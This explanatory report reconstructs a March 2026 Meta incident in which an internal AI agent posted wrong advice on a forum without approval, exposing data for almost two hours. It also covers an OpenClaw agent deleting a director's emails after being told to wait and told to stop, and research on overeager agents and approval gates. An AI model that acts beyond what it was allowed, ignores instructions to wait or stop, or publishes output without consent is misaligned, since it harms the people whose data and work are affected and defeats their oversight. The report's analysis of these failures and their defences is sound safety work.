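# The March 2026 data exposure at Meta caused by an internal AI agent's advice

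## AI agents, the internal forum and severity levels at Meta in early 2026

In mid-March 2026 an AI agent inside Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorized to see. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, drawing on internal communications and an unpublished incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) followed with statements from Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton and reported the incident's internal severity rating as "SEV1".

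### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A plain chatbot shows that text to the user as an answer. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that can search files, run commands, send messages or post on a forum. The connecting software gives the model a written list of the tools and a format for calling them. When the model's output matches that format, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer.

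The following example is hypothetical and does not describe Meta's tool. Suppose an engineer's agent has two tools, "read thread" and "post reply", and the engineer asks it to look at a colleague's question and explain the problem. The model outputs a call to "read thread", and the software fetches the question and passes its text to the model. The model can then output its analysis as plain text, which only the engineer sees, or put the same analysis in a call to "post reply", which tells the software to publish it to everyone who reads the forum. Unless the software holds the post until the engineer allows it, the format of the output alone determines whether the analysis stays private or becomes public.

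An agent with a posting tool can deliver a wrong answer directly to other people, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer reaches them only if the user passes it on.

### What "similar to OpenClaw" implies

The Information describes the tool in the incident as an in-house agent tool similar to OpenClaw, and Clayton told The Verge that it was "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". OpenClaw is an open-source personal AI agent that acts through its user's own accounts and files. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) recalls that it was popular that spring and used many tokens, the small chunks of text by which companies meter the use of language models. The Verge reports that such agents are meant to take actions on their own, and that a month earlier one had deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without her permission.

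The comparison therefore mostly indicates the range of things the tool could do. An agent of this kind can do roughly what its user can do through connected accounts, such as opening a document or writing to a colleague. Clayton's description of the tool as "similar" leaves open which accounts it could use, whether it could run commands on Meta's systems, and whose permissions it acted under.

The second half of the phrase, by contrast, suggests that the agent's access was limited. A development environment is usually a place where engineers write and test code at some distance from the live systems that serve the public. A secure one would presumably restrict what the agent could access, but the agent could evidently still post on the forum, which is the only one of its abilities that doesn't have to be inferred.

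### The agents Meta staff were using

On 22 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, relying on people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was building an agent to help him with his job. It also described the tools already spreading among his staff. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* reproduces long passages of the report.

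One of the tools was My Claw, a personal agent with access to its user's chat logs and work files. It could contact the user's colleagues, or their agents, on the user's behalf. CTech, a business news site, adds that My Claw ran locally on employees' computers and could also access their email. A Meta employee built another tool, Second Brain, on top of Anthropic's language model, Claude. It indexed project documents and answered queries about them, and the Journal described it as something between a chatbot and an agent. The employee's announcement said it was "meant to be like an AI chief of staff". eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* describes both tools similarly, but it summarizes the Journal's reporting and adds little independent evidence.

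Some of the Journal's sources also described a group on the internal messaging board where employees' agents exchanged messages. Meta had just bought Moltbook, a social-media site for AI agents, and had recently acquired Manus, a startup whose personal agents carry out tasks for their users. Some Meta staff were using Manus at work. So by March 2026, posts by software were not unusual in at least some parts of Meta's internal boards.

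The Verge does not name the tool in the incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, the entry for this event in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it only as "Meta internal AI agent". It may have been My Claw, which resembles OpenClaw in both name and description, as a personal agent with access to its user's files and the ability to write to colleagues. Second Brain fits less well, since the reports present it chiefly as a way to search documents. The Journal's passages on My Claw and Second Brain do not connect either one to the exposure. The tool could also have been one that employees built themselves, which Meta was encouraging them to do. It is unlikely to have been Hatch, an OpenClaw-like product that Meta staff were trying out in September 2026, because, according to Pearl, reports of its development date from May, and in September employees had had access for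 only several weeks.

### Pressure to use AI

The Journal reported that AI use had become a factor in employees' performance reviews, and that staff across the company described being encouraged to attend AI tutorials several times a week and to join frequent hackathons. Pearl cites a 20 March New York Times column in which Kevin Roose wrote that Meta was rewarding heavy users of AI and chastening the rest, and mentioned leaderboards. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing", which *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) defines as driving up one's own AI consumption to look good in internal statistics, whether or not it helps the work. Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, repeats The Information's figure that Meta's workforce used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, and attributes a large part of it to senseless use.

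Meta has disputed part of this account. In September 2026 it told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to judge their impact. Clayton told Wired that this was a clarification. He said Meta had always assessed people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. Cornelißen reports that some employees disagreed. According to Wired, the revised guidance dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion, which implies, despite Clayton's denial, that it had been one. For March 2026, the Journal's version looks better supported.

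TechSpot, summarizing a Reuters investigation from August 2026, reports that Meta's infrastructure teams had also raised concerns about AI-generated code as early as March. According to an internal post in April, agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". According to other internal posts, major technical and security incidents had risen 40% over the previous year, and the staff time spent responding to them had risen 70%. These figures cover far more than agents and do not separate the causes. Meta declined to comment on them to Reuters.

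Meta wanted its engineers to use AI tools for tasks like answering a colleague's technical question, so the engineer's use of an agent in the March incident was unremarkable, although this background does not explain why the engineer chose to use one.

### The forum and the data behind it

An internal engineering forum works much like a public question-and-answer site, but for a single company's employees. Someone stuck on another team's system describes the problem and waits for a person who knows the system to reply. The thread stays up for others who have the same problem. Meta had particular reason to rely on these exchanges, because asking a colleague is often the quickest way to find out how something works when little is written down. In a 2022 account of Meta's engineering culture, which he quotes in his newsletter, Gergely Orosz found surprisingly little documentation and very few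 explanatory comments in the code compared with other large technology companies.

The reporting on the incident does not describe Meta's internal forum in any detail, but people normally trust the answers on such forums. A reply shows its author's name and usually their team. The author has often worked on the system in question and would be embarrassed to be publicly wrong about it. Other specialists may also be reading and can object. Readers who follow the advice without checking every step are relying on these safeguards, mostly without thinking about it. An agent's reply appears in the same place and layout, but it may have been posted without anyone who has experience of the system reading it first. INCIBE's *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, discusses the incident in the context of companies' growing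 use of autonomous agents, with technical support among the main uses.

Bad advice on a forum can expose data only if someone's action changes who may read the data. Access control is the set of rules that decides which data each employee or program may read or change. Typically, each person or program has an identity, each data store has a list of the identities or groups allowed in, and the system checks that list at every request. An engineer who fixes payment software might be able to read payment logs but not private messages. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its task needs. This limits the damage from both mistakes and malice, because people and programs can affect only the data they have permission to use. The principle also applies to permission to change the rules. If one engineer can add a large group to the list for a sensitive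 store, one wrong instruction can open that store to the whole group. The data is then exposed, meaning that people without authorization can reach it, whether or not anyone looks.

### How Meta ranks and reviews incidents

Meta's engineers call a serious incident a SEV. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Meta staff on predicting which code changes will cause trouble, expands the abbreviation as "Site Event". Employees file a SEV when a product's core function fails and there is no workaround, when many customers report the same critical issue, or when there is an important privacy, security, pricing or billing problem. A data exposure can therefore count as a SEV even if every product works normally.

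The number after "SEV" gives the severity level, but sources disagree on where SEV1 ranks. The Verge calls it the second-highest rating Meta uses. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a study of Facebook's data centers with incident data up to 2018, describes a three-level scale with SEV1 at the top. Its examples of a SEV1 are the outage of an entire Facebook product or of a data center. A SEV2 might take down one feature, and a SEV3 might be a contained failure that users barely notice. SEV1s were rare, at least for network equipment. In 2017, about 4% of incidents involving core network devices, the device type with the most SEVs, reached SEV1.

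Both descriptions may be right for their time. Many technology companies number their severity scales from zero, and if Meta added a "SEV0" after 2018, SEV1 would have become the second-highest level. This is a guess, since The Verge does not name the highest level and the 2019 study lists nothing above SEV1. The Verge's report is the better guide to an event in 2026 because it was written at the time, so this section treats SEV1 as the second-highest level. The 2019 study's examples may no longer fit the label, so they are not evidence that Meta ranked the March exposure alongside a total outage of Facebook.

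On either reading, the rating measures how serious an incident was at its worst. The 2019 study describes a SEV's level as a high-water mark that engineers do not lower as the repair progresses, so a brief exposure of very sensitive data can receive a high rating and keep it after someone has closed the gap. The rating does not show who or what caused the incident, whether anyone opened or misused the data, or how dangerous an AI system is. An engineer who made the same data reachable through a typing error could cause the same SEV1.

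After staff fix an incident, they review it. Maurer, who led Facebook's web foundation team at the time, wrote in the 2015 article *Fail at Scale* that the reviews were not meant to assign blame, and that nobody had lost a job because an incident they caused came under review. Reviewers examined how staff detected the problem, whether the right people got involved quickly, what fixed it, and what would prevent a repeat. *Blameless Incidents*, the USENIX abstract of a 2019 Facebook talk, describes the same attitude toward blame and says that the program covered incidents of every size and that reviews were open to staff. Meta was still using the process in 2026. Gergely Orosz reports that it opened a SEV investigation that June, after attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool.

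The incident report that The Information saw presumably came from this process. In the records behind the 2019 study, the employee writing up a SEV had to choose a root cause but could choose "undetermined", which accounted for 29% of network incidents. The study defines a root cause as an event without which the failure would not have occurred, and a single SEV can have several. By that definition, the agent's reply and the employee's decision to act on it were both root causes of the March exposure.

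## What happened, step by step, and how it is known

Outsiders know the sequence of events from journalists who saw Meta's incident report or questioned the company, and from other outlets that summarized their articles.

### Where the account comes from

Jyoti Mann of The Information broke the story on Wednesday 18 March 2026, working from the incident report and internal Meta communications. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to the outlet, so there is no real doubt that it happened. The documents are also fairly good evidence for the details, because Meta staff presumably wrote them for colleagues rather than the press, and did so within days of the event. But documents written so early may contain first impressions that a later review corrected.

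Only subscribers can read past the opening of Mann's article, which states the outcome and then recounts events in order until the agent posted its answer. For what happened next, most readers depend on outlets that summarized the whole article. The fullest summary is Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, which covers the employee who followed the advice, the engineers who gained access, and an unnamed source who said there was no evidence that anyone had used that access. Two shorter ones are Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The three differ enough in wording and detail that they don't look like copies of one another, so where they agree, they are probably reproducing what Mann wrote.

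The Verge was the only other outlet to add new information, in the form of a longer statement from Clayton, Meta's spokesperson. It had published the statement by 19 March, when Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quoted its article. Clayton is the only source for the claims that an employee replied to the agent in the thread, that the tool ran in a "secure development environment", and that the agent took no technical action beyond posting. No outlet reports having checked these claims against the documents.

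Most other coverage repeats these two outlets' reporting. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, on the news site Futurism, credits both. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* credits The Information and quotes a short comment that Meta gave the Guardian, in the same words it had given The Information. Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* cites another news site, Trending Topics, which cites The Information.

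Ten articles that agree provide much less corroboration than they seem to, because their information comes from one set of internal documents, at least one unnamed source and Meta's press office.

Later reports gave even less detail. In June 2026, Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, an article about a different data leak at Meta, covered the March event in a single sentence, which said that an agent's unprompted action had "dominoed into a security breach". Quartz (2026) then cited Engadget when it reported that an autonomous system had acted on its own initiative and caused a breach. Neither account mentions the employee who followed the advice or adds a new fact.

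### The sequence

1. A Meta employee, the questioner, posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum. The Information reported this from the incident report and internal communications.

2. Another Meta employee, a software engineer, used an in-house agent tool to analyze the question. This comes from the same documents.

3. After the analysis, the agent posted an answer in the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information attributes the post to the internal communications in particular. The post carried a label showing that it came from an AI. Clayton described a disclaimer in the footer to The Verge, and The Decoder, which names only The Information as its source, also mentions a label.

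4. The questioner replied in the thread and acted on the advice, which was wrong. The reply is known only from Clayton's statement. Engadget and Privacy Guides identify the questioner as the person who acted, and The Verge reports that the advice was inaccurate.

5. That action had knock-on effects, and some engineers gained access to systems that they had no permission to see. Engadget calls this a "domino effect" and The Decoder a "chain reaction", presumably both paraphrasing the same passage in Mann's article. According to The Decoder, the systems contained sensitive corporate and user data.

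6. After almost two hours, the unauthorized access ended. The duration is in The Verge, which also reports that Meta had resolved the issue by the time of its article.

7. Meta rated the incident SEV1. The Verge and Privacy Guides both report the rating, the latter from The Information.

The order of events is mostly well established, because nearly every step depended on the one before it. The exceptions are the questioner's reply and the rating. The questioner might have replied before trying the advice, perhaps to ask about it, or afterward, to report the result. Meta could have assigned the rating while the data was still exposed or after the access ended.

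None of these accounts gives a time of day for any step. The "almost two hours" is only the length of the access, from step 5 to step 6. The gap between the agent's post and the questioner's action could have been a few minutes or a whole day. The length of that gap matters for judging how the error got through, because other specialists who read the forum needed time to see a wrong answer before they could object to it.

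### The date

The Information and The Verge both wrote that the incident happened "last week", which, taken literally, means between Monday 9 March and Sunday 15 March. This is consistent with the "mid-March" date given by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. However, two public databases date the incident to 18 March, the day The Information published its article.

One is the AI Incident Database, whose editorial rules probably explain the choice. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the date of the event or, if that is missing, the date when the harm first occurred, then the date of a filing or first report, and finally the publication date. The only article attached to the entry is The Verge's, which doesn't name a day. Daniel Atherton, who also edited the entry, would then have used the date of the first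 report. The entry may be older than this version of the guide, which dates from October 2026, so he may have been following a slightly different rule.

The other database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Software generated its entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, language models classify whether the group describes an AI incident, and another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The process runs every day on news events one to four days old. A date produced this way is likely to be the date of the news coverage.

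An article in VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, first reports that Meta confirmed the incident to The Information on 18 March, which matches the other coverage. It later refers to "the March 18 Meta exposure", which contradicts that coverage by using the confirmation date as the date of the exposure. Anyone who builds a timeline from the databases will date the exposure three to nine days too late.

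### Who acted, for how long, and how much data

The accounts also differ on three points within the sequence.

| Account | Who acted on the advice | Duration | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | "an employee" | almost two hours | not stated |
| Engadget | the questioner | two hours | not stated |
| Privacy Guides | the questioner | almost two hours | not stated |
| The Decoder | "a second employee" | nearly two hours | not stated |
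| Landymore | "another employee" | almost two hours | "troves" |
| ITPro | "the employee" | over two hours | "huge amounts" |
| Techzine | the questioner | about two hours | "large amounts" |
| INCIBE | the engineer who consulted the agent | about two hours | not stated |

The exposure probably lasted just under two hours, as The Verge, Privacy Guides and The Decoder report. Only ITPro says "over two hours". It attributes that figure to The Information, but Privacy Guides and The Decoder summarized the same article, so ITPro's version is probably a mistake. The difference may be only a few minutes.

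It matters more whether the person who acted on the wrong answer was the employee who had asked the question and was waiting for a reply, or a third employee who came across the thread later. Engadget and Privacy Guides both say it was the employee who asked. Techzine agrees, but its account is too far removed from the documents to be strong evidence. The other news reports are vaguer but compatible with this.

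Clayton's statement to The Verge also suggests that the questioner acted on the advice. He said that the employee interacting with the system knew it was a bot, as the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread indicated, and that "the engineer that acted on that" should have known better or made other checks. He seems to have meant the questioner both times, since the engineer who had started the agent would hardly have needed a footer to know what it was. But Clayton did not say outright that the same person asked, replied and acted, so this identification is only probable.

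Clayton and ITPro's headline both call the person who acted on the advice an engineer, but the software engineer in The Information's opening is the person who ran the agent. INCIBE seems to have merged the two, since in its version a single engineer consults an agent on a forum and receives the faulty instructions. That conflicts with The Information, which clearly describes one employee asking the question and another using the agent.

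None of the eight accounts gives a number of files, records or affected users. ITPro's "huge amounts" may paraphrase something in the subscribers' part of Mann's article, since ITPro again credits The Information. The other two outlets that use such words could have taken them from there as well. Still, such words are weak evidence without a figure, and Engadget, Privacy Guides and The Decoder, which worked from the same article, left the amount out. The SEV1 rating doesn't indicate the amount either, since it reflects how serious the incident was. The safest description is an unknown quantity of company and user data.

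A smaller disagreement concerns the kind of data exposed. The Information and The Verge both describe it as company and user data, while Privacy Guides describes it as internal data "about employees and users". Data about employees is one kind of company data, so Privacy Guides may be more specific or may have paraphrased loosely. The wording in The Information and The Verge is closer to the documents.

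### Claims that changed hands

As outlets repeated the story, some statements lost their original source, most importantly the reassurance that nobody exploited the access. Engadget's summary attributes it to an unnamed source, who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or that the data had become public. The Decoder puts this in the same sentence as the spokesperson's assurance that no user data was misused, so both appear to come from Meta. Techzine attributes it directly to the company. Engadget's attribution is the most specific and probably the right one. Without it, readers would mistake one anonymous person's report for an official finding. Engadget's summary doesn't indicate whether that person had read the access logs or only heard what colleagues said.

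Accounts also differ on the source for the additional issues that contributed to the breach. Engadget credits Meta's internal report. Privacy Guides writes that "the employee" told The Information about them, without specifying which one. Both could be true if Mann read the report and also spoke to someone at Meta. Engadget's version is more plausible, because The Information says it saw the report and doesn't mention interviewing either of the employees in the thread.

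Other details have no visible source. INCIBE writes that Meta's security teams detected and contained the exposure, and that the company immediately restricted access and reviewed the systems involved. It lists two references, a 19 March item from the website AIbase and the Guardian's 20 March report, but doesn't attribute this passage to either. Somebody must have ended the exposure, and Meta's incident process makes a later review likely. But Engadget, Privacy Guides and The Decoder include nothing about how Meta found the problem. The questioner could have noticed it, or an engineer could have reported seeing an unfamiliar system. The sequence above therefore leaves out INCIBE's account of how the exposure ended.

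VentureBeat first writes that the available evidence "suggests" the failure came after the agent had proved its identity to Meta's systems, then states as fact that the agent held valid credentials throughout. The website ComplexDiscovery also states the credentials claim as fact and later cites VentureBeat's analysis. Neither gives any evidence specific to Meta. The claim is plausible to the extent that the agent must have had some way of posting on the forum, but it is unknown whether it used the engineer's account or its own, or what else that account could have done. VentureBeat acknowledges that nobody had yet explained the exposure publicly "at a forensic level".

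### What is not public

The missing facts include most of those an outside engineer would ask for first:

- The language model behind the agent. It need not have been one of Meta's own, since at least one other tool that Meta employees used ran on Anthropic's Claude.
- The question and the advice. Without them, nobody outside can judge whether the error was obvious or one that a careful specialist might have missed.
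- The systems and data affected, beyond the phrase "company and user data".
- The number of people who gained access. Engadget's "some engineers" is as close as the accounts come.
- How Meta detected the exposure, and who ended it and by what means.

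## How the agent came to post without approval

According to the internal communications that The Information saw, the agent posted its answer "without approval from the employee". That could mean that Meta's tool should have asked for approval and didn't, or that nobody had built an approval step for forum posts. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) counts the March post among its three leading examples of agents harming the organization that runs them. It also defines "unauthorized autonomy" as an agent taking consequential actions "without required human confirmation". The March post fits that definition only if Meta required confirmation, and none of the news accounts reports that it did.

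### From a request to analyze to a post

Meta has not published a log of the session, so the steps below are a general explanation of how such agents work.

The model's next output depends on its context, which is all the text it is working from. Once the agent has read the thread, its context contains the engineer's request for an analysis and the questioner's request for a solution. Many models then write out a plan. A plan for "analyze this question" might end with an explanation to the engineer, but it might also end with an answer to the questioner, because the questioner asked for one and developers train models to finish tasks. If the agent has a posting tool that doesn't require approval, that answer goes straight to the forum.

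An agent can act without approval even when there is no attacker or software fault. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, uses the term "overeager" for an agent that is trying to help but "takes initiative beyond what the user would approve". In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server.

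Developers often set different permissions for reading than for actions that change what other people see, such as posting on a forum. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code reads and searches files without any check, but a second model reviews most shell commands and calls to outside services before they run. The engineer reportedly asked the agent for analysis, which needs only read permission. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would have had no permission to post on the forum.

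### Three places for an approval gate

For a forum post, an approval gate can sit in the model's instructions, in the agent program, or in the forum itself.

A user might tell an agent, "show me the draft before you post anything". This instruction takes seconds to write and works with any tool, but it is only text in the context, and nothing forces the model's output to comply. The user may forget it or word it loosely, and the software may drop it from the context during a long session. Yan (2026) observes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that such an instruction "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary".

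The agent program includes a confirmation step. When the model outputs a call to the posting tool, the program holds the call and shows it to the user, who allows or rejects it. The model can't skip this step, because the program carries out the call. The step fails if the developers left posting off the list of actions that need confirmation, if someone has set the program to allow posts in advance, or if the user clicks "approve" without reading.

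The forum's server could also enforce its own permissions, by refusing posts from agents or accepting them only as drafts for a person to publish. That protects readers even when the model and the agent program both fail, but only if the server can tell an agent from its user. If the agent uses the engineer's account, the server will treat it as an employee who is entitled to post. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized. Permissions can also be wrong from the start. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realize. And a forum permission can't distinguish posts the engineer wanted from posts the engineer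 didn't, so an agent allowed to post for one task may be able to post for any task.

The March post carried an AI label. If the forum added the label, it could identify agents' posts and could have held them back. If the agent program or the model wrote the label into the text, the forum may have had no way to identify them.

### Summer Yue's inbox

A few weeks before the March incident, an AI agent acted without approval after another Meta employee had told it to wait. Summer Yue, a director of alignment in Meta's superintelligence lab, had been using OpenClaw to sort email. Fortune (2026) reports that she ran it on a Mac mini and had tried it for weeks on a test inbox. She then gave it her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her 23 February posts about what happened next.

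The agent started deleting Yue's emails. Willison's description of her screenshot lists four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, where, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she ended all the running processes. Fortune reports that she lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that she lost hundreds of emails. The smaller loss is more likely, since a command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

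Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the agent program has a model summarize the conversation and then continues from the summary. Her test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, but her real one triggered it, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Presumably the summary included the task of clearing out the inbox but omitted the condition attached to it.

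She did not present compaction as the whole explanation. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find, adding, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she messaged it during the deletions. Afterward the agent produced an apology and recorded a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval before acting, but that rule is another written instruction, with much the same weaknesses as the one that had just failed.

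Later experiments support Yue's explanation as a possible mechanism. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox, tools to read and delete email, and an instruction not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user message merely prompted it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept the instruction. Even when the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

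Summaries seem especially likely to omit this kind of instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that on average only 17% of such conditions survived across several methods of compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

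The result also depends on the model. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated reported agent failures in a simulated environment and tested current models on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 runs of their version of Yue's case.

Compaction may not explain the March post, even though both cases involve Meta staff and similar agents. Yue published her instruction, but none of the accounts of the March incident mentions an instruction to wait that the agent could have lost. Compaction also needs a long session, and a forum question and answer are short, although the agent could have read a great deal of code or documentation along the way. In the experiments of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, up to about 90% of conditions survived when the conversation was a tenth of the usual length. Meta's tool was also only "similar" to OpenClaw,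 so it may have handled long sessions differently.

### Written instructions compared with technical limits

Clear instructions reduce unwanted actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary jobs in which they could go too far, such as tidying a folder that held some trash and the only copy of a set of live passwords. Each job came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. Removing that statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% for one model in Claude Code, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results came from 76 hand-picked jobs, and the effect was only 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the jobs.

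The choice of agent program made the largest difference in this study, more than the model or the wording of the prompts. Across 500 jobs, Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a program that asks the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks across the models tested, so its agents did not stay in scope by doing less. The two programs differ in other ways, so asking the user may not explain the whole gap.

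In their replication study, Wang, Alam and colleagues compare types of defense more directly. They added defenses from incident reports and vendors' fixes to some of their rebuilt incidents. The results below are totals across the five models they tested.

| Type of defense | Example | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | a rule in the prompt | 26 of 198 (13%) |
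| Checks on tools | a list of allowed actions, limited credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Confirmation | a simulated user approves each action | 0 of 135 |
| Data-flow tracking | software follows where data came from | 0 of 141 |

The rows cover different incidents, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The "instructions" row also combines models with very different results. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39 sessions, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39. The perfect score for confirmation depends on an ideal user, a program that approved only what the task called for. Even with this user, GPT-5.6-luna finished its task less often with confirmation (7 of 27 sessions) than without any defense (94 of 234), although the other four models finished more often with confirmation.

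Two of the rebuilt incidents resemble an unrequested forum post. In one, many agents worked side by side, and half of them couldn't finish because someone else had received the key they needed. Even when the prompt forbade messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted on a shared message board listed in their configuration. That version also had a sentence about scoring, which may have added pressure. In the other, which the study lists as "wiki edits without approval", GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 12 of 30 runs and in none of 60 control runs without the cause that the original report blamed. If a model oversteps in fewer than half of its runs in the same situation, an employee could use it several times without trouble and conclude that it was safe, much as Yue did with her test inbox.

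The paper does not discuss the March exposure, and Meta is not among the six companies and products it names as most often involved in the 253 incidents it catalogs. It therefore provides evidence about agents of this general type but does not test any explanation of what happened at Meta.

### How people answer approval requests

In its post on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It raised the figure to 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

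A controlled study in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the automated reviewer that Anthropic was about to make its default, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading repetitive prompts.

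Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Yan found a similar problem among people without a software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including "send or publish information", and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 actions that exceeded the request and went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133.

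A confirmation step for forum posts could still have helped. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do seem to read requests that are rare and substantial. A draft post shown with the name of the forum is more like a plan than like one of many routine shell commands, and it would have given the engineer a good chance to notice that the agent was about to answer in public. The engineer would have been less likely to catch the error in the advice, because that required knowing enough about the questioner's problem.

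### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta had published a design rule for agents on 31 October 2025, more than four months before the incident. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a defense against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email. Until developers can reliably detect such attacks, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

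- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally. ("Changing state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a database.)

In the attack Meta has in mind, A lets malicious text in, B gives it access to something valuable, and C lets it do damage. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. An agent that needs all three should not run without human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

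On a plain reading, the March agent had C, because a post changes what the forum contains. It may well have had B, unless the "secure development environment" that Clayton described kept it away from sensitive data. Whether it had A depends on how one classifies colleagues' posts. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that has B and C. Its developers remove A by filtering what it reads by author, and Meta notes that they aim to minimize human intervention. A question from a Meta employee would presumably pass such a filter. An agent set up this way satisfies the rule and can post on the forum without human approval.

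The agent might also have complied in a second way. In Meta's example, an email assistant that reads untrusted mail and has access to private data may still write to trusted recipients without a person checking each message. If fellow employees count as trusted recipients, the same reasoning would allow an internal post. If the agent had also read web pages or other outside material and Meta counted the post as C, the rule would have required approval or some other reliable check. The reporting doesn't indicate how Meta classified the tool, or whether it applied the rule to in-house agents.

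Meta designed the rule to stop attackers and wrote that it was not sufficient against "agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges", so it would be unfair to call this a hole in the rule. Those three problems are closer to the March incident than prompt injection is. Meta also described the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which in this case would have meant letting the agent read the forum but not post on it.

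### Which explanation fits the March post

The Verge reports that the reply was meant only for the engineer, not the public thread, but later says it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer. Both statements can be true if the engineer was supposed to see the answer first and might have posted it afterward. "Meant" may also describe how the tool normally worked rather than what this engineer intended.

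An approval gate would probably have stopped the post if the engineer wanted the analysis for private use. But an engineer who was planning to answer the colleague might have glanced at the draft and approved it, and the wrong advice would have reached the forum anyway.

Four explanations are compatible with the published accounts, and different internal records would confirm each of them.

| Explanation | What it would mean | Evidence that would confirm it |
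|---|---|---|
| No gate existed | The tool could post and had no way to ask first | The tool's code and design as they were that day |
| Posting was allowed by default | A confirmation step existed, but a setting let forum posts through | The session's permission settings and a record of who chose them |
| The request was ambiguous | The engineer's words could be read as asking for a posted answer | The exact text of the request |
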